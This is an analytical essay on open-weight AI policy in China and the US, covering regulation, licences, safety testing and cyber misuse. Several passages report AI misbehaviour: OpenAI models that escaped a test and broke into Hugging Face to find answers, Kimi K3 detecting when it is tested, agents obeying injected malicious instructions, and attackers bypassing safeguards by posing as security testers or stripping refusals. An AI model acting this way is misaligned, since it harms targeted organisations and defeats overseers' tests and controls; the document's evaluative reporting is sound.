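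The argument is much weaker on solving problems, because a fix works only if the people using the model want it. Suppose a hospital finds that an open model gives wrong doses for children. Every hospital will want a fix, so a corrected version will spread. If a tester finds instead that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, the people who want that help will keep the old copy, as Seger and colleagues had pointed out. Inspection is therefore a good defence against accidents but a poor one against deliberate misuse. The freedom to repair a model can also make it more dangerous. Investigators found that users could fairly easily remove the political censorship from Chinese models, which helps a newspaper in Nairobi, but users can remove a refusal to discuss nerve agents by similar methods.

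Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, offered a fuller defence in June 2025. As chinapolicy summarises it, he argued that community scrutiny and faster discovery of flaws already control some of the risk, so regulators should not simply copy the rules for closed models. He proposed instead sorting open models by risk and dividing responsibility between developers, hosting platforms and users. Alibaba has an obvious interest in light rules for open models, but the proposal would at least make someone responsible for acting on the flaws that the community finds.

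### What companies and the state gain

Chinese companies are short of the chips that train and run large models. Luong cites an estimate that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025.

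A company with few chips can gain a lot when others build on its models. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had made by fine-tuning an Alibaba model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Qwen and Llama. ByteDance and DeepSeek each saved the cost of training a base model from scratch for these releases.

But the scarcity of computing power better explains why Chinese labs build efficient models than why they give them away. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves computing power whether or not DeepSeek publishes the weights. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to necessity.

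Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA software, and have little reason to switch until popular models run well on other chips. Cheung and Wang point out that once a model's weights are public, Huawei and other chipmakers can tune their products to it. These chipmakers are still far behind Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Developers who want to help Huawei have a reason to publish their weights, but they could also share them with the company privately.

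Of the commercial motives, overcoming foreign distrust most clearly requires companies to publish their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in a November 2025 interview that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American bank may refuse to send customer data to a server in Beijing but agree to run a Chinese model on its own computers. The model's developer earns nothing directly from that bank, but hopes some users of the free model will later pay for its other services, as Alibaba hopes to sell cloud computing to Qwen's users. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether this will be profitable.

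### How DeepSeek's R1 changed the market

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model works through a problem step by step before it answers. It was free and relatively cheap to run, and many users found it good enough, though it was not the best model for every purpose. Investors were shocked that a Chinese company could get so close to the frontier, and Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before in US history.

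Open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, by Luong's count. After R1, some companies that had kept their best models closed began to publish them, and others relaxed their licences.

| Company | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024): public weights, with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use | R1 itself: MIT licence, which allows almost any use |
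| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 (2024): research use only for two of the sizes | Qwen3 (April 2025): Apache 2.0, another permissive licence; Qwen 3 Max closed |
| Baidu | Closed models; its chief executive publicly championed them | Ernie 4.5 (June 2025): public weights |
| Zhipu | Closed flagship model in 2024 | GLM-4.5 (July 2025): public weights, MIT licence |
| ByteDance | Doubao models closed | Doubao models still closed |

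Li said that R1 changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders, who saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Baidu's reversal was more striking, because its chief executive had been among the loudest Chinese advocates of closed models. Competition probably mattered here too, since it is hard to charge for a closed model when customers can download a similar one for free.

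Chinese companies differed over how openly to release their models. ByteDance publishes some smaller models but keeps Doubao, its main family, closed. Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max through an API. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported that in January 2026 Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The State Council had called AI an "international public good", but this did not oblige either company to publish its best model.

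It is unclear how much the government had to do with the rest. Luong counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, a rise that coincided with state funding and encouragement. The official Chinese count is much higher, at 1,509 by July 2025, perhaps partly because some counts include altered versions of existing models. DeepSeek, however, seems to have had little or no direct state support, although the government had trained many of the engineers and created good conditions for open releases. The government publicly endorsed the company only after its V3 model had attracted attention, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium.

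### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese regulators were meanwhile becoming more worried about open models. In September 2024, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to risks and remedies. A year later, with help from universities and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei, they published version 2.0, which gave open models much more attention. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

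Version 2.0 added two main risks. One is that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything built on it. If a thousand companies fine-tune the same Qwen model, their versions may all inherit the same weakness. The other is that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", which is close to what Bengio had argued in Paris seven months earlier.

The drafters proposed only one technical remedy for these risks, a more thorough assessment of how flaws spread from base and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It addresses inherited flaws, but better assessment after release would not stop a criminal from deliberately fine-tuning a model to write malware.

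Other remedies in the framework apply to AI in general, and some would be hard to use on a published model. The drafters suggest "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, but a developer cannot trigger these on a copy that someone else is running. They also want developers to leave sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. This would still have some effect after release because the model would not have learned the material, although a user with the right data could train the model on it.

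The drafters also introduced a system for grading risk by how intelligent a model is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A regulator can judge a model's intelligence before release, but how an open-weight model is used, and how widely, depends on people who have not downloaded it yet. A regulator would therefore have to grade an open model on its abilities and on guesses about its users.

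The framework was voluntary, but its predecessor, version 1.0, had quickly led to formal standards. Four months after its release, one of the two bodies drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, the same body invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk.

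Beijing still supported open source. The State Council had promised a thriving open-source ecosystem only weeks before version 2.0 came out. In the same month, Gou Husheng, who heads a state-owned consulting company, wrote in *Qiushi* that China's open models had broken the American monopoly on closed systems. He also warned against both slamming on the brakes and flooring the accelerator. Officials chose different settings for their warnings and their promotion of AI. They released the framework, with an English translation, during a national cybersecurity week, and Sheehan and Singer judge that its audience was mainly domestic. The following week, at the United Nations, Chinese diplomats urged other countries to follow China in spreading AI through their economies.

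## The partial US embrace of open weights in 2025

On 23 July 2025, two months before Chinese regulators published their list of open-model risks, the Trump administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which made open models part of the national AI strategy. Most of the plan covers other matters, such as data centres, electricity, chips and federal use of AI, but one part is headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, rightly called this a strong endorsement. However, the plan committed the government to very little, and American companies continued to keep their best models closed.

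### What the Action Plan recommended

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, reproduced by AGORA) gives several reasons for supporting open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on the provider of a closed model. Businesses and governments can use them on data that is too sensitive to send to another company. Academics often need the weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. The White House also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It therefore wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values".

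Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, found the practical reasons sensible but pointed out that most startups building on open models were using Alibaba's Qwen. American startups were therefore already avoiding dependence on closed American models by using open Chinese ones. Larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models.

The White House recommended five actions:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies
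- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme
- put that programme on a permanent footing
- publish a new federal plan for AI research
- have NTIA bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models

None of these pays a company to publish weights or protects it from lawsuits if it does. Cheaper computing would help a startup that trains a closed model just as much. The plan's long list of recommendations on federal agencies' own use of AI does not mention open models.

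A year earlier, NTIA had proposed monitoring open models and restricting them only if the evidence called for it. The White House now asked the agency to promote the use of open models and did not mention monitoring.

The plan leaves the decision whether to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer". This protects companies from federal interference if they want to publish and from federal pressure if they don't. But the developer would bear only a small part of the damage if a release went badly wrong.

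Trump's officials wanted the United States to lead the world in open models, whereas Biden's had tolerated them while waiting for better evidence. AEI, a Washington think tank, called the embrace of open models one of the plan's most striking departures from the Biden administration. The legal change was smaller than that suggests, since Biden's officials had also declined to restrict open weights and had exempted them from the AI Diffusion Rule.

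### Testing frontier models and Chinese models

In a separate part of the plan, the White House warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers.

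This part does not mention releasing weights, call for testing before release, or specify what should happen if a model does badly. A developer could learn from CAISI that its model gave real help with a pathogen and still publish the weights without contradicting the plan.

Officials justified the testing partly by saying that, because the US leads in AI, the risks in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. But the government gets that warning only while the developer keeps the model closed, because adversaries can get the model on the same day its weights are published. The plan also calls for keeping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", and for helping companies protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff. Publishing only models well behind the frontier could reconcile these goals with support for open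 models, but the White House did not propose that.

The White House plan's most concrete measure against misuse applied to synthetic DNA rather than AI models. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on promises. Such a check works even if an attacker has removed a model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for overlooking this kind of defence. Someone without federal funding could still buy from a supplier that did not screen, although the White House also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

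The White House asked CAISI to check Chinese models for security problems, including vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger). The worry here is that a developer might harm the people who use its model, whereas in the argument from proliferation the danger comes from the users. The White House also asked CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek's models.

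The White House also had political requirements for American models. It wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an executive order on this the same day, as CSET notes. The Chinese rules are much broader, because they govern what chatbots may tell the public, while the American ones covered government purchases. Even so, an international reviewer would have to allow for Washington, as well as Beijing, wanting to test a model's politics.

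### OpenAI publishes gpt-oss

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun to reconsider the company's position months before the Action Plan. In an online question-and-answer session in early 2025, recorded by Willison, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that this was not the company's highest priority.

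In July, about a week before OpenAI planned to launch an open-weight model, Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests. Gizmodo quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He meant that OpenAI could not retire it as it does its old closed models. Shortly before their company published a model, both men thus accepted a central premise of the argument from proliferation, that releasing weights can't be undone.

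OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and can run on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Both have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, like Alibaba's Qwen3. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for misuse, as an attacker might, and said the results informed its decision to publish.

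On OpenAI's own reasoning tests, gpt-oss-120b performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model the company had launched in April. Two days after the open release, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, without releasing the weights, so a ministry that wanted to use OpenAI's best model still had to send its data to someone else's computers.

Altman gave several reasons for releasing the models. He told Fortune (2025) that he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States and "based on democratic values". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, citing CNBC, reported him as saying that without an American release, the world would mostly build on Chinese open models. He added that this was not the only factor in the decision, but that it "loomed large". In his launch announcement, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*, he predicted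 that the models would do far more good than bad.

*Open weights and AI for all* (2025), by OpenAI's policy staff, developed the argument about competition. It said that the country with the most widely adopted models "shapes the global standards that others follow", and called models a form of soft power. It argued that free American models would give "swing states", countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology, a reason to choose American technology. It also praised the Action Plan and presented gpt-oss as a contribution to the plan's goals.

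The plan cannot have started the project, though, because Altman had meant to launch the model in mid-July, before the plan came out. OpenAI had also told the White House in March, in a submission about the plan, that the country needed both open and closed models. If there was influence, some of it may have gone from the company to the government. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) attributes the release to the many Chinese open models that followed DeepSeek's R1, an explanation that fits both Altman's account and the dates.

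### Meta becomes more cautious

While OpenAI was preparing to publish weights, Meta was becoming less certain about publishing its own. Its Llama models were still the most downloaded family on Hugging Face that summer. On 30 July, a week after the Action Plan, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that is far more capable than people. He wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but that he expected new safety concerns and the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

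SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, interpreted this as a pullback from open release, but Zuckerberg's letter did not name a model that Meta would withhold or a capability that would make one too dangerous to publish. He cited safety, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model also has a commercial reason not to give it to competitors, and outsiders could not tell from the letter how much each reason mattered.

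Either way, the letter showed a weakness in the US strategy. The White House wanted leading open models but left developers to decide whether to release them, and developers take the greatest commercial risk, and perhaps the greatest safety risk, when they openly release their strongest models.

### California's SB 53

California did set some conditions on release. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom approved a narrower bill by the same senator, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used in any later training by the same developer.

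The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no exemption for open weights. Its duties apply when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, and fits it better than selling API access, which doesn't let anyone copy the model. The statute mentions open source only once, in a list of groups whose views the state's technology department must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions.

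Some duties apply to every developer above the compute threshold, and others only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty | Who must comply | Effect when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model, including its intended uses, no later than its release | Every covered developer | Same as for a closed model |
| Publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, no later than release | Large developers | Readers learn of a danger when it may be too late to withdraw the model |
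| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | The part on securing weights covers only "unreleased" ones |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them | Every covered developer | The developer may never learn what happens on other people's machines |

A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike the proposed SB 1047, the new law does not forbid dangerous releases. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it sets no standards of its own and requires companies only to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore publish weights despite an alarming assessment, as long as it summarised the result honestly and its own framework allowed the release.

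Legislators also wrote a version of marginal risk into the law. A developer does not have to count the danger from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". It could therefore leave out a virus protocol that is already in a textbook, but not one that is available only from a rival's chatbot. This makes it harder for developers to justify their releases by pointing to other developers' models.

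The law is weaker on what happens after release. It covers only developers who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so someone who downloads a frontier model and cheaply removes its refusal training would have no duties under it. Most Chinese open models of 2025 were probably below the threshold too. By the estimates Luong cites, even Qwen3-Max, a closed model and Alibaba's largest that year, used only about a seventh of 10²⁶ FLOP. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

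### American and Chinese reasons compared

By late 2025, American and Chinese supporters of open models were making several of the same arguments. OpenAI's claim that widely adopted models set global standards resembles Zhang Huibin's prediction for Chinese models. Both governments also warned against dependence on foreign suppliers, though each worried mainly about the other country's. The White House wanted to stop rivals from making American allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology", while Chinese officials complained of monopolies and sanctions.

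The US and China differed more over poorer countries. Chinese diplomats made inclusion central to their case for open models. The Action Plan's section on open models does not mention inclusion, and the plan offers American technology to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". AEI and OpenAI made the inclusion argument on Washington's behalf, with AEI pointing out that open systems will probably be the main way people in the Global South access AI. In practice, a Kenyan ministry could download gpt-oss without joining any alliance, or Qwen without endorsing Chinese policy.

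American officials and companies also appealed more openly to values in arguing for open weights. A model reflects some of its developer's choices, and many users will never change them. But anyone can retrain gpt-oss, so a government that wants a propaganda tool can train a model "based on democratic values" to argue for something else.

Neither government had answered the proliferation argument against open weights. Chinese regulators had stated part of it in their September framework, but without a good remedy. The White House recognised that models might become dangerous and wanted to test them, but did not discuss how publishing their weights would add to the danger.

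Altman's point about competition could be part of an answer. If comparable Chinese models are already available, withholding an American one does little to stop an attacker. This argument applies fairly well to gpt-oss-120b, which by December was well behind the best Chinese open models in users' votes. It does not fit the White House's goal of *leading* open models well, because a model that leads the field can do things no downloadable model could do before, so its marginal risk is likely to be greatest.

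OpenAI tested the risk of one model more directly, by trying to make it dangerous before publishing it. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as too dangerous. No federal rule required the test, so another American company could have published a stronger model that summer without testing it for misuse.

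## What tests and attacks showed about open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Most safety tests measure how a model behaves in the form its developer released, which isn't enough for a model that users can change.

### Testing a model as an attacker would

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, to make two versions of gpt-oss. They trained one on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web search. They trained the other on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a practice system. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High", the level at which its own policy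 calls for extra safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group then reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level, even with OpenAI's own training tools, which the company considers the best in the field. OpenAI also ran the biology tests on other open models. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b, although Wallace and colleagues said the release might slightly improve open models' biology capabilities.

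Kapoor and colleagues had asked for this kind of comparison with what people could already get. It is good evidence about August 2025 but weaker about later years, because anyone who kept the weights can try again with better methods.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, as Chinese regulators recommended in September 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had tested this a month earlier by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, could survive. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

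The filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model can write good software without knowing much virology, but it is hard to see how it could do so without understanding what makes software fail.

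### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published the evaluation of DeepSeek called for in the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model.

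CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details in a simulated environment. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

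The hijacking result shows a risk to DeepSeek's own users. A Kenyan ministry that let a DeepSeek agent read its email would be at risk even if it ran the model on its own servers. The jailbreak result matters less to the dispute over open weights than it seems to, because a criminal who runs a model privately could remove the refusals from gpt-oss too. It suggests that DeepSeek took less care than its American rivals, but it does not show that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones.

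The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nonetheless grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

### Chinese risk evaluations

Chinese researchers also tested for catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In July 2025 the laboratory applied the framework to recent Chinese and foreign models, sorting them into green, yellow and red zones. A red result would mean suspending development or release.

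No model reached the red zone in any of the seven areas the laboratory studied, and none reached yellow for cyberattacks. In biology and chemistry, however, the researchers could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Several of the tested models were open, so their developers could no longer control deployment.

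The seven areas included AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their developers. So at least some Chinese work on AI *anquan* covers the same dangers as Western work on catastrophic risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an estimate of how far open models were behind closed ones in hacking. It compares each open model with the closed model that had the most similar results, then counts the months between their release dates.

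AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that a data analyst might manage to 8 that would normally need someone with at least ten years in cybersecurity. It also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take over the network, a model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI separately tested one of the models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (Z.ai), and published the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

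| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
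| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

UK AISI concluded from these results that the best open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

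GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was four months old, but this doesn't mean that open models would match the best closed model of June 2026 by October. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Open models had not yet matched those jumps, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether they would.

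### Kimi K3

The next leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out weeks later. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July under a licence that TechInformed describes as custom.

According to CAISI (2026), testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. One they could run was ExploitBench, in which a model has to build working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The gap was largest at the most serious stage, when an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while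 Kimi K3 never reached it.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, "The Last Ones", which has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

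The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards but did not need to switch off Kimi K3's, which did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. They were therefore comparing what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. Someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards would gain far more from Kimi K3 than these scores suggest.

About three months after the April jump, the best open model was still well behind. This is consistent with a lag of 4 to 7 months, but also with a much longer one.

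Testing can also do little when the testers have no power over a model's release. American and British officials had evidence about Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but only because the company had already put the model online. They could use that evidence to warn people but had no way to delay the release.

Anzen Research, a little-known private group that audits AI models, also tested Kimi K3 and found that it nearly always detected when it was being tested. A model that can do this might behave better in tests than in ordinary use, which is a problem for regulators who rely on tests. Anzen published its logs and settings so others could repeat the work, and warned that some results measured the hosting company's filters as well as the model.

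### Attacks with DeepSeek

On 17 October 2026, a China-linked hacking group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began attacking more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The attacks CrowdStrike studied spanned 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) lists targets including foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike counted about 140 targets as compromised, including cases where it had only moderate confidence, and confirmed further activity by the attackers inside nine of them.

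Vapor Panda, a China-linked hacking group, used ARTEX, free software that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the group ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person gave the agents instructions in Mandarin. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500.

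Vapor Panda already knew how to hack, having attacked governments and energy companies since 2021. The marginal risk from the model was mainly that the group could work faster and attack many more targets at once. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's prediction that such tools will allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously".

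It is less clear that the attacks depended on open weights. Vapor Panda could have run DeepSeek on its own machines or paid a company that hosts it. Other ARTEX users clearly do rely on hosted models. Amazon caught some of them stealing the keys that customers use to access AI services and using those keys to pay for more attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). If Vapor Panda used a hosted model, the host could have noticed and blocked the group. But because DeepSeek's weights are public, the group could then have moved to another host or its own servers.

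An FBI alert on 13 November covered a wider set of attackers. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the ARTEX systems the FBI had analysed. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when users describe an attack as a security test. The alert also showed how hard it is to recall anything that people have copied. ARTEX's developer took the code offline on 8 October, but in early November researchers still found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

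TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, had reached a similar view in August. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports the firm's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, but said hackers liked DeepSeek for its capability, low cost and light safeguards. It had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

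There is less evidence that criminals run altered models privately, as one would expect when they use their own machines. The threat intelligence company Flashpoint reported in August that criminals were running models without safeguards on private systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits, but that count doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

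An attacker with an open model can still fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes one hacker in Zhuhai, China, who used a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets. At least three of the model's own attempts failed because the target required a login or had turned off automatic login. The attacks with confirmed effects were ones the hacker carried out by hand, and none of the intended victims was fully compromised. Unit 42, the research team that found the campaign, also saw signs that the hacker had tried American tools.

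Closed models have been used for serious attacks too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets by presenting the work as a defensive security test. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. Claude's safeguards failed at first, but Anthropic could still detect the group and cut off its access.

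### Hugging Face's defence

The clearest case of open weights helping a defender also began with closed models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, explains how it worked out what had happened.

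The attacking agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline from the log and identify which passwords and other credentials the agents had touched. It first tried closed models through their APIs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

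Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. The developer of a closed model could fix the refusals by checking who its customers are and letting trusted security teams do more, but those teams would still have to send it their data.

After this incident, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The company has an interest in promoting open weights, but OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with open-source models when the two companies made contact. The case shows that a defender benefited from a capable model whose use no supplier could restrict, but not that the defence needed a Chinese model or the best open one.

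### What a lag of 4 to 7 months means

Suppose a company uses a closed model released in January to find 100 serious flaws in its widely used program, and repairs 15 a month. If an equally good open model comes out in May, after 4 months, 40 flaws will still be there for attackers to find. If it comes out in August, after 7 months, the company will have repaired them all. With a 10-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025, the company would also have had about three months to get customers to install the repairs.

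Installing repairs quickly matters. CrowdStrike (2026) examined flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the real attacks it saw on these flaws came within 48 hours of the demonstration. So even if a software company used its head start to write a repair, customers who took a month to install it would still be exposed.

Only defenders who can use the closed model get the head start. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, it took that advantage from foreign defenders. A bank in Nairobi without access would still benefit when large software companies repaired their products. But it could not check its own systems with a model of that quality until a comparable open model came out, and attackers would get that model the same day. Officials who want to use the lag between closed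 and open models for defence therefore have a reason to give foreign defenders access to closed models, even if they also want to restrict open ones.

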